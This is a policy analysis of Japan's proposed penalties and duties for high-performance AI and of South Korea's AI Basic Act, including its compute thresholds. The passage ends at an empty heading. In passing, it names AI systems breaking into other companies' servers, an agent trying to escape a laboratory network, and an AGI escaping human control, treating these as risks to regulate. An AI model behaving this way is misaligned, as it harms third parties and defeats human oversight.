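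Members of the group had already criticized Article 16 at their first meeting on 28 October. One said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and that the law might now need to require some disclosures. Another pointed out that the article covers infringements that have already happened, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only threatened (日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026)). Kiuchi had read the article more broadly, telling parliament that a risk to people's rights was enough.

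The difference is tolerable for a deepfake, since officials can learn from the first victims' complaints and protect others. In the case of the attack on the power grid, it could determine whether the government asks about a model's hacking ability in the autumn or only after the blackout in January. Officials may request information at any time under their general power to collect it, but a developer can ignore the request.

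### Informal pressure at home and abroad

Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, advice that a company may legally refuse but usually follows. A company that depends on its reputation doesn't want customers to hear that it ignored the government, and it will have to deal with the same officials again. Industry often helps write the guidance it later receives. The working group, for example, includes the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Companies also know that if guidance fails, a law may follow.

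This pressure probably works on many Japanese companies. A bank, for example, needs a licence and deals constantly with its regulator, which can bring up the bank's use of AI in any conversation. The panels' belief that Japanese businesses may comply too anxiously also suggests that these businesses will take unenforced guidance seriously.

But ministries have often had formal powers to back up their informal pressure. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal refused to follow advice from METI's predecessor to cut steel production. The ministry threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave way. Since October 1994 the Administrative Procedure Act has forbidden officials to punish a company for declining guidance. The Cabinet Office also does not license AI developers or control anything they need as much as Sumitomo needed coal.

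The incentives have limits even within Japan. The Japan Association of New Economy wants the state to reduce a company's liability for damage if it followed the guidelines. The association argues that companies otherwise have no incentive to follow soft law. It may be exaggerating, since it has an interest in lower liability, but it would have little reason to ask for a further reward if reputation and good relations were enough.

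Japan has some influence over foreign developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want Japanese customers, and all sent representatives to the working group's hearing on 11 November. But companies have much less reason to hand over embarrassing test results at an official's request than to attend a meeting about rules that may bind them. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers, 日本時事新聞 reported.

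The government could have named the businesses that did not cooperate with its inquiries, but it did not, which made reputation a weak sanction. In 2024, the AI Strategy Team had already noted calls for publishing names in cases of AI misuse. Publicity might embarrass a company that sells to Japanese banks, but it would probably matter less to a developer whose customers and investors are mostly outside Japan, or to an anonymous group that releases an open-weight model.

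Possible future legislation is a stronger form of pressure, but a foreign company responds to it only if it expects the law to pass and to apply to it. The Act had a review clause from the beginning, and some businesses still did not cooperate. In late November the government settled the outline of an amendment that would require companies with high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents, with penalties for those that don't comply, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

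## Penalties for refusing the state: Japan's proposed duties for high-performance AI

As late as April 2026, Japan's AI rules imposed no fines or mandates (Clifford Chance, *Still no fines, still no mandates*, 2026). This is still the law, because parliament has not yet received the amendment that would change it. But between 28 October and 27 November, a Cabinet Office working group went from a first discussion to the outline of a bill with both duties and penalties.

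George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group. On 11 November it heard from six companies and discussed a four-point draft from its secretariat. A week later the members considered a fuller outline in writing instead of meeting, and the outline of the bill followed on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the government wants to finish the text early and submit it to parliament, but gives no date. In mid-November IT之家 relayed a report by the news agency Kyodo that the government would publish an overall reform plan by the end of the year. As of 5 December 2026, some of the proposal's most important details are still unspecified.

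AI-assisted cyberattacks were an early reason for the change. Officials redrafted the Basic Plan in June with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). By November the working group was also worried about terrorism and about AI causing serious harm by behaving unexpectedly. One member pointed out that Japan's industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, so no rules covered companies while they were developing and experimenting with a model (日本時事新聞).

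### The five elements

In its outline of 18 November, the group listed five things that the law should contain.

1. Providers of high-performance AI must take measures to keep people safe from certain risks.
2. They must report serious harm when it occurs, and must also answer when the government asks for a report.
3. The government may recommend safety measures to a provider and, if necessary, order it to take them.
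4. Providers that break the duty to report or disobey an order face penalties.
5. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) gets a larger role, which the group has yet to define.

According to Kyodo's account of the later outline, relayed by IT之家, the first duty would, for example, require a provider to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The provider would also have to prevent the AI from doing things nobody intended, such as breaking into another company's servers. OpenAI's models did much the same to Hugging Face in July.

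This duty is a goal in METI's sense, because the examples describe results and leave the method open. A provider could train the model to refuse, filter the requests, vet its customers or do all three. Someone will still have to decide how good the result must be. Users keep finding ways around safeguards, so every provider would violate a law that required its model to refuse every dangerous question.

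### What the government could punish

The group calls its penalties indirect because they punish the refusal of a government request or order, not the unsafe conduct itself. The members rejected direct penalties for anything a company does, or fails to do, in developing or using AI. As 日本時事新聞 explains, a provider that neglected a safeguard would breach its safety duty, but the government could not punish it for that alone.

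Suppose a company in California sells a coding agent in Japan. Its engineers remove a filter that blocked code for attacking industrial control systems, because the filter also hindered honest customers. The dates below are invented.

| Date | What happens | Can the government punish the company? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company removes the filter. | No. |
| 1 October | Officials hear of it and ask for a report. The company answers on time. | No, though it could if the company refused to answer. |
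| 20 October | Officials recommend restoring the filter. The company declines. | Probably not. |
| 10 November | The government orders the company to restore the filter within a week. | Not yet. |
| 18 November | The filter is still missing. | Yes, for disobeying the order. |

If the company had restored the filter on 16 November, it would have paid no penalty under the amendment, although its agent had run without the filter for eleven weeks. This would be true even if criminals had used the agent in October. Victims might still sue, and prosecutors could charge the criminals under existing law.

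The "probably" in the table reflects an ambiguity in the group's wording. In one passage the members describe a penalty for refusing either a request to report or a recommendation, but their list of elements includes only the duty to report and orders. Kyodo and Jiji also describe a penalty for disobeying an order. A second ambiguity could matter more. The duty to report includes reporting serious harm when it occurs, so a provider that hid a serious incident might face a penalty before any official made a request. The wording of the bill will decide both points.

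The indirect penalty avoids the panels' 2025 objection that a penalty needs a precisely defined offence. It is hard to define in a statute how safe a frontier model must be, but an order to restore a particular filter by a particular day is precise enough for a court. Officials can issue a different order when the technology changes.

The group has not chosen the type of penalty or its maximum. For comparison, its papers cite the EU's turnover-based fines and civil penalties of up to $1 million in American states such as California. Both apply to breaches of the rules, so a provider can incur a penalty without first defying an official.

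### Which risks, models and companies

The secretariat first divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into a few specified ones and all others. It saw a strong need for hard law in only one of the four combinations, high-performance AI that poses a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the other three.

The specified risks are misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive terrorism, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption to society. The last would at least partly cover an AGI that escapes human control, for which the panels had found no existing law. The new duties would still not cover the Osaka supermarket chain and its biased hiring chatbot. The chain is a user, and Kyodo says the penalties will not apply to users. Discrimination is also not one of the specified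 risks.

The duties would cover models that could play a central part in causing serious harm. The group has not yet turned this into a test of capability or training compute, and it may exempt specialised services that carry little risk by design. Members worried that companies would become too cautious if they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

The service must also have a certain level of use in Japan. Above that level, the group wants foreign providers covered as a matter of course. It reasons that a Japanese law should apply only to services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that companies need to be able to tell that they have duties there. Domestic use is a sensible way to let companies know they have duties, but it is a poor measure of danger. The criminals who attack the power grid could be working from another continent with a model that has almost no Japanese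 customers. Its provider might have no duties under the amendment, however capable the model was.

Companies that only build another company's AI into their products would be largely exempt from the new duties. The group thinks the upstream provider is better placed to make a model safe, and warns against imposing the same obligations on both. This is reasonable for a travel company that adds an American model to its booking site, but it depends on the law already securing the upstream model's safety. If the travel company downloaded an open-weight model from an anonymous developer, officials might have no upstream provider to reach. Members raised anonymous open-weight models at their first meeting, but the published scheme does not address them separately. It also appears to exclude models that a company never offers as a service.

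### What the companies asked for

The six companies at the hearing were NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld OpenAI's papers and those of Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, so outsiders cannot compare what OpenAI wanted with what the group proposed a week later.

Anthropic Japan supported clear rules for the most advanced developers and wanted government oversight. It was willing to accept legal duties to report serious incidents and to write a risk report every six months. In return, it wanted each evaluation and report to count in every country. Reports that developers already file under the Hiroshima AI Process would count towards the Japanese duty.

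Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the group not to impose duties that apply before release. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan, and handled through the existing system for reporting cyber incidents. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it released its model weights.

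SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model subsidiary, was more concerned about trade secrets and foreign competition. It asked officials to demand only the information they needed. It also argued that if the rules did not cover services run from abroad, the burden would fall on the companies that took precautions in Japan.

日本時事新聞 notes that the outline overlaps with these requests in many places. The group wants Japan's rules to fit those of other countries, promises to be careful with trade secrets, and hopes to avoid duplicate paperwork. The overlap does not prove that the companies wrote the policy, and the group's members had already called for rules that work on foreign providers at their first meeting, two weeks before the hearing.

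The group chose to regulate by capability, which is closer to Anthropic's position than to Google's call for universal standards. Providers would have to report incidents once serious harm occurs, which is close to what Google wanted, but the group also wants the government to be able to demand information when serious harm is only threatened. The five elements do not include six-monthly risk reports, so the group proposed less regular disclosure than Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, had offered.

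### Deterrence, speed and information

An indirect penalty gives a provider little reason to act before officials ask. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 million yen and there is a 10% chance that the government will notice if it is missing. Installing it now costs 100 million yen, while waiting until ordered to install it costs 10 million on average. A larger penalty would not change this, because a provider that obeys the order in time never pays it. If the government could also fine the provider for failing to install the safeguard earlier, any fine above 900 million yen would make waiting more expensive on average than installing it at once.

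Real providers have other reasons to take precautions. They fear lawsuits and lost customers, and those that sell in Europe can already be fined for neglect. Japan gets some benefit from this European deterrence without writing a similar rule. But the deterrence doesn't reach a provider that does not sell in Europe, and the EU's powers do not oblige anyone to tell the Japanese government about a danger.

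The sequence of request, recommendation and order may be far too slow to prevent a fast catastrophe. If officials learned in the autumn that a model could attack control systems, they might get the provider to restore a safeguard before an attack caused a blackout in January. They would not have time to do this if attackers began within hours of the model's release. An order to the provider would also not affect stolen copies of the weights.

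At the first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The group later decided against direct penalties, and emergency orders are not among the five elements. Japan's personal information law could serve as a model for emergency orders. It has a similar sequence of recommendations and orders, but the regulator can skip the recommendation when the matter is urgent. An equivalent power over AI providers would save days or weeks, and the government would still punish only refusal. The bill would also need to specify whether an order can require a provider to suspend a model altogether.

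The proposal is much better at getting information. A company currently faces no penalty for ignoring an Article 16 inquiry, but the amendment would let the government punish it for refusing to answer. This power would be useful even during an attack, because a provider's logs might show which other grid operators the attackers had asked its AI about. An engineer who learned this on the first night could disconnect the next target.

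The government would still have to know what to ask. A provider might not have to report that its internal tests had revealed a dangerous ability, or that an agent had tried and failed to break out of a laboratory's network, because neither is serious harm. Officials might not learn of such events until the press did. Six-monthly risk reports and a duty to report near misses would both help. Whether companies answer truthfully will depend partly on the maximum penalty, because a developer might rather pay a small penalty than disclose something embarrassing.

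### Agile governance with an enforceable part

The amendment would keep agile governance in place. The group sees no need to change Japan's policy of promoting AI research and use, and considers it inappropriate to regulate development and use in themselves. The ministries are also revising the voluntary Guidelines for Business. At least in the examples Kyodo gives, even the new safety duty sets a goal and lets providers choose how to reach it.

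Politicians and advisers had already argued for this mix of soft and hard law. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published in May, included a section on moving from the strength of regulation to the design of trust. The party promoted a "responsible" agile governance that combines soft and hard law, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). A month later, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council made a similar case in *成長戦略の実現に向けたAI時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026). They wanted officials to revise rules constantly and to specify results instead of methods. They added that modernising the rules could mean new or stricter ones where the risk required it.

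The speed of the review also counts in favour of the agile approach. The AI Promotion Act had been fully in force for less than fourteen months when the group first met, and the government reopened it without waiting for a catastrophe in Japan. The group cited growing concern about misuse and unexpected behaviour, the laws of Europe and California, and the companies that had not cooperated. A government that wants to learn before an accident needs to act on these kinds of evidence.

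In 2021, METI's study group went further, proposing turnover-based fines that would be reduced for companies that reported their own problems. This would give a provider a reason to look for missing safeguards before officials asked about them. The working group has kept the idea of punishing companies that refuse to cooperate, but so far it has not proposed fines for the missing safeguards themselves or leniency for companies that report their own problems.

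## A framework act: what South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea already has a general AI law with duties, orders and fines, while Japan has only outlined one. The Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, known as the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026. It passed the National Assembly by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to ZDNet Korea.

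The Act's Enforcement Decree sets thresholds and procedures. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has added non-binding guidelines on how to comply, so a company's duties are in hard law but most of the practical detail is in soft law. MSIT also announced draft notices on how to carry out the safety duties, in March for high-impact AI and in July for high-performance AI. Neither notice was final by 29 October, according to the daily newspaper Busan Ilbo.

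### Support for the industry

As passed, the Act had 43 articles, only six of which (Articles 31 to 36) contained the main duties of businesses. Much of the rest is about promoting AI. The law firm Cooley mentions support for research, data centres, small companies and entrepreneurs, as well as a national AI committee chaired by the president, a policy centre and an AI safety institute.

Amendments have added more support. Since 21 July 2026 the science minister has been able to certify that a product uses AI, which gives its maker advantages in public procurement. Universities and companies can set up officially designated AI research institutes, and job seekers are now among the groups whose AI costs the state may subsidise. The labelling and high-impact duties had applied since January, although NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026) describes them as starting in earnest on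 21 July. A further amendment, passed in October, requires organisations that build training data in government projects to share it through a public platform called AI Hub, the news agency Newspim reports.

### Who has duties

The Act regulates two kinds of "AI business operator". Developers build AI and provide it to others, while "AI-using" operators offer products or services that use a developer's AI. People and organisations that only receive these products or services are "users" and have no duties. The Act also applies to companies abroad if their AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. AI for national defence and security is exempt. The presidential AI strategy committee decided on 6 November to seek separate legislation for it, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

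The Act has separate duties for generative AI, high-impact AI, and high-performance AI. The decree identifies high-performance AI partly by training compute of at least 10^26 operations.

The duties for generative AI are about transparency. An operator must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI, and must label what the AI produces. Both duties fall on the operator that serves the user, not on the AI's developer, according to Andrew Eichen's guide for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The label on ordinary text or pictures can be a watermark that only machines can read, if the operator also tells the user once in plain words that the content is AI-generated. Deepfakes need a label that people can see or hear. A realistic AI-generated video, for example, must show a logo throughout, though a film-maker may use a less intrusive label.

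These rules help honest companies inform their customers. But a fraudster who makes a deepfake with a properly labelled service counts as a user, so the Act does not punish them for removing the logo, and prosecutors would need another law.

### High-impact AI

High-impact AI is the Act's term for AI used in listed areas where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Article 2 lists ten areas:

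- energy supply
- drinking water
- the health-care system
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- judgements with a serious effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils up to secondary school

The government can add others by decree.

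Under the guidelines, a system in a listed area qualifies only if it could also have a significant effect. The operator must assess this and document the answer before offering the system. The criteria vary by area. For decisions about individuals, they include whether the person could recover from the harm. Recoverable harm is also one of the conditions for agile governance to work. An operator that is unsure can ask MSIT, but Eichen notes that the ministry's answer does not bind a court.

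Whether a system counts as high-impact often depends on human review. Suppose the Osaka supermarket chain bought a hiring chatbot for a branch in Busan. The chatbot would probably not be high-impact if a personnel manager read every application and made the decision, but it probably would be if the manager simply invited the twenty applicants it ranked highest.

Software that balances the load on a regional power grid could be high-impact AI, because energy supply is on the Act's list of areas. A general-purpose model that criminals use to attack the grid would not count as high-impact because of that use, since nobody offers it as a tool for supplying energy. The Act could regulate the model's developer only through the duties for high-performance AI.

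### A hospital buys a diagnostic tool

Suppose a hospital in Daegu buys a tool that marks possible tumours on chest scans. A company in Seoul built it on a general-purpose model from California. The AI Basic Act lists medical devices as an area where AI can be high-impact, and whether this tool counts depends on its class under the Digital Medical Products Act. Giving a doctor the final say does not exempt it, though a person's final say might exempt a hiring tool. This example assumes that the tool is high-impact.

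The Seoul company did not train the underlying model, but Eichen reports that a company counts as a developer under the guidelines if it builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. The hospital is harder to classify. It provides a service using an AI system it bought, which would make it an AI-using operator on Eichen's reading, but it could argue that it provides medical care, not AI, and is therefore only a user.

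| Duty | The Seoul company, as developer | The hospital, if it is an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for risks in the design and training data, such as too few scans from older machines. | Look for risks on its own wards, such as doctors who stop checking scans that the tool has passed. |
| Explanation | Document how the tool works and what data it learned from. | Publish how patients can ask for an explanation, and answer them. |
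| User protection | Test for errors and attacks, and build in an emergency stop. | Test the tool in the hospital, take complaints and arrange redress. |
| Human oversight | Set out when a doctor should step in, and build the controls. | Make sure that a doctor can overrule the tool or switch it off. |
| Documentation | Keep evidence of these measures for five years. | Do the same. |
| Impact assessment | Make efforts to assess the effect on basic rights. | Make efforts to do the same. |

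The hospital would also have to tell patients that it uses the tool. It could adopt the Seoul company's measures for the first three duties if it had not materially changed the tool, but it would still have to handle oversight and documentation itself. If it is only a user, it has none of these duties under the Act, though medical and privacy law still apply.

The impact assessment is the weakest requirement, because a company only has to try to complete one. Companies do have an incentive to finish, since public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

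It is unclear how much the law requires of the California developer, which may have separate duties if its model counts as high-performance AI. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, complained in October that the law puts duties such as risk management on both developers and the companies that use their AI. The federation thinks a company that turns a general-purpose tool into a high-impact one should manage the resulting risk. It also wants developers to be required to share safety information, because at present they need only make efforts to do so, the Busan Ilbo reports. The Seoul company may therefore have a legal duty to manage risks that it can't fully see. For example, if the model misreads scans from one make of machine, the developer's staff in California are best placed to know why.

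### Orders, fines and the year of grace

MSIT can demand documents and inspect a company when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach, and Cooley writes that this power includes suspending a service that threatens safety.

A company risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) if it fails to give users advance notice of AI, fails to appoint a required representative, or disobeys an order. Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine, but Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) does not. According to Shin & Kim, the sanction for neglecting the high-impact duties or leaving off a label is a corrective order. Most of the Act's penalties are therefore indirect, like those in the Japanese outline.

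The fines are also tiny for a large company. For one with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. An order to suspend a popular service would cost such a company far more than the fine, but only if the company obeyed the order.

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds:

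- total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue of 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year
- an average of one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year

A company that MSIT has fined for disobeying an order also needs a representative in Korea. The representative submits the company's reports on high-performance AI, requests rulings on whether its AI counts as high-impact, and supports its safety measures. This gives officials someone in Korea to question, but no access to the model. A small laboratory that releases a dangerous open-weight model for free might also fall below all the thresholds.

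MSIT has suspended fines until January 2027 at the earliest, but lawyers differ on whether the suspension also covers corrective orders. Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them, while Shin & Kim says they are on hold too. The law supports Eichen, because a policy of leniency does not repeal the ministry's powers. In practice, however, an order normally follows an investigation, and MSIT intends to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. As of early December 2026, MSIT does not appear to have announced any fine or corrective order under the Act.

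If the Daegu hospital's tool missed tumours and patients died, the exception would let officials investigate and order a correction to protect the next patients. But an exception that depends on deaths comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. The suspension is temporary, but even after it ends, the ministry will need to suspect a breach or receive a complaint before it can use its powers, and the victims of a misused model may not know whom to complain about.

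### Criticisms and replies

Lawyers say companies cannot tell whether the Act covers them. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee gave the example of a bank that screens loans with AI it built itself. The bank provides loans and keeps the AI in-house, so it could claim to be neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, and would have little reason to challenge the result. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the law to rule it out, ZDNet Korea reports. She also asked whether high-impact AI includes software that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically, and how much weight an AI score must carry in a human decision.

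The Federation of Korean Industries also wants clearer treatment of in-house AI, but mainly to lighten its members' duties. It asked MSIT to treat internal tools differently from commercial services unless the tools are high-impact. That exception would keep Kang's bank within the Act, so the two proposals are compatible.

MSIT has replied with guidelines, a help desk and a promise of more examples. Ha Jung-woo, the strategy committee's vice-chair, said in November that legislation centred on the Basic Act should be predictable for companies and reassuring for citizens, according to the Electronic Times. Further guidance would help a bank that wants to comply, but it would do less to restrain one that prefers the convenient reading, because only a court or the legislature can settle what the statute means.

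Civil society groups object that the Act protects the wrong people. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, argued in January that the "users" it protects are often hospitals, banks and public bodies rather than the people whose scans or applications the AI assesses. Article 3 states the principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible, but there is no fine for violating it. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said at the November seminar that the Act deals too little with compensation and with dividing blame between developers and operators. He wants companies to keep records that investigators can use to reconstruct an accident.

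The main answer to Minbyun's complaint is that patients can still sue under ordinary law. But a patient who does not know that AI read the scan, or why the reading was wrong, will struggle to prove a case. Jeong also warned against adding rules merely because someone expects a problem, and wanted the government to estimate the social and economic effects of new rules first. That advice is sensible for rules on compensation, but less so for rules on catastrophic risk.

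Start-ups complain of the cost, and surveys have found few of them ready for the Act. Some of the burden is real. Under the guidelines, a high-impact operator should appoint overseers who are independent of its development team, but in a company of eight people, almost everyone may be on that team. Start-ups that build on foreign models also have to get information from much larger companies. The Act offsets some of this burden with subsidies and by letting operators reuse a developer's measures. However, the flat ceiling on fines is harder on start-ups, because 30 million won could be several months' salary for an engineer but is negligible for Google.

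MSIT says it is starting with light enforcement because companies need time to prepare and immediate penalties would cause confusion. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry rejected some companies' calls to suspend the duties themselves. This was a reasonable compromise, since companies can find the unclear passages by trying to comply, without being fined for an honest misreading.

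Because investigations are mostly on hold, the ministry hears from companies that find the rules burdensome but learns much less about unreported breaches. It has partly made up for this by including civil society in the 50-member group that has been reviewing the Act since March.

### Hard law with a light touch

The Act is hard law, but it is light-touch in most respects. It bans no type of AI outright and does not require a licence before release. Operators classify their own systems, and non-binding guidelines set much of what they must do in practice. Korea is ahead of the EU in regulating medical AI, though. The Act already applies to the Daegu hospital's tool, while the EU has postponed its rules for AI in medical devices until August 2028. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, expects that Korea may borrow the EU's detailed criteria when it revises its provisions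 on deepfakes and high-impact AI, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026).

The government has also continued to issue pure soft law. On 24 August 2026 it announced national AI ethics principles based on human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. The last of these is about sharing AI's benefits with future generations, not preventing a catastrophe. The seven principles are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. "There are no sanctions for not following them," Choi told the Korea Times. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports that an industry official considered them things developers obviously had to do anyway. The government plans to add case studies and checklists for particular sectors.

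Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would treat AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact, and a third would make operators limit in advance what an AI agent may do.

The bill most relevant to catastrophic risk came from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, whether or not anyone uses them in one of the ten listed areas.

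MSIT planned its own revision for the last quarter of 2026, and a drafting team has been turning the review group's proposals into articles since September. Where members disagree sharply, the team may write two versions of an article.

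## Training compute as the trigger for safety duties

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to very powerful AI regardless of its use, so in principle it could cover a model that criminals use to attack a regional power grid. Companies covered by the article must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

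*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called this a world first when the Act took effect. It was a first only among countries, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and California's frontier law since 1 January 2026.

If Article 32 covered the model in the power grid case, its developer would have to check whether the model could attack control systems, reduce the danger and report the results to the minister before any attack occurred. Japan's outline includes no such routine report. Article 32 does not, however, set a level of safety that a model must reach. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) notes that critics say the Act's assessments and reports focus on process and pay little attention to whether the resulting system is safe.

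Non-binding guidelines of 22 January 2026 explain how companies can work out whether the article applies to them, look for reasonably foreseeable risks and submit their results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*. The ministry's draft notice on high-performance AI would add binding deadlines. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it and describe its first response within another seven days. Within 15 days of the first report, it would have to explain the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a recurrence.

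BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the ministry that these deadlines were too short. California normally allows 15 days for a first report, and requires one within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A day is already a long time to wait for a first report during a winter blackout, but BSA has a point about the final report, because the engineers who must explain the cause may still be repairing the damage.

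The draft defines an incident as harm caused by a malfunction of AI "or the like". A model that writes effective attack code for a criminal has not malfunctioned, so its developer could argue that this is not a reportable incident.

### Three conditions at once

Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree limits these duties to AI that meets all three of the following conditions:

1. Its developers used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total to train it.
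2. It applies the most advanced AI technology.
3. It risks having a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

Training compute of 10^26 operations is therefore necessary but not sufficient to trigger the safety duties. Some summaries list compute as the only test because they describe the draft decree of November 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced that draft in *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made compute the main criterion and left room to add risk factors. The ministry said it had considered advances in the technology and overseas rules, including an American standard of 10^26.

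The EU, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission but can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In Korea, Article 32 does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it turns out to be.

Another problem with the third Korean condition is that a developer must know its model may be dangerous before it has a duty to check whether it is. A developer that has never tested its model for hacking ability can say in good faith that it knows of no hacking risk.

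The ministry has not publicly identified any model that qualifies. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that in September 2025 the ministry said no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10^26 operations, though it expected some to do so soon. In January 2026 the government still believed that no existing model met the criteria, Jie reports. But outside estimates had put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If those estimates are right, the September statement was wrong, and the January one could be true only if Grok 4 failed one of the other two conditions. Grok 4 was one of the leading models of 2025, so it seems unlikely to have failed the condition about advanced technology.

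### Counting the operations

The threshold refers to the total number of operations, not to a speed, although the ministry's English press release wrongly adds "per second". A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Only active parameters count, because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token.

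The table applies the formula to two invented models and three real ones, using the developers' published figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Invented model B | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | 102% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
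| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom, around the turn of 2026) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2% |

SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 519 billion total parameters, was one of the largest Korean models when it was released. The company would have needed about fifty times as much training compute to reach the Article 32 threshold. Newer Korean models may be larger, but for now Article 32 is mainly relevant to foreign developers.

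The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. This was a fair measure of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods.

One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters pretrains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. It then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so reinforcement learning adds 4 × 10^24 operations, or 44% of the pretraining total.

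Another is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. The smaller model may acquire much of the larger one's skill with 1% of the training compute. Developers also use large models to write training data, and the formula leaves out the compute this takes.

A training-compute threshold also leaves out the compute spent when someone uses the finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that testers who limit this compute can underestimate what an AI agent can do. A criminal group with a large budget could therefore get more out of the same model than a tester with a small one.

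The Korean draft notice would count more than the formula does. It includes all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), so it probably includes reinforcement learning. A company could leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to performance, but BSA complains that the draft doesn't define "substantial". It is also unclear whether a distilled model's total would include the compute used to train the model it was distilled from.

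BSA also found that a customer's additional training can shift the safety duties away from the original developer. If a developer stops training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a customer adds another 6 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26. If the other two conditions hold, the customer takes on all the duties of Article 32, including assessing risks from training it had no part in, while the original developer, which knows the model best, has none. The rule then gives the duties to the wrong company, though this won't happen often, since the customer's share alone is three times the compute used to train A.X K1.

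### Frontier models below the threshold

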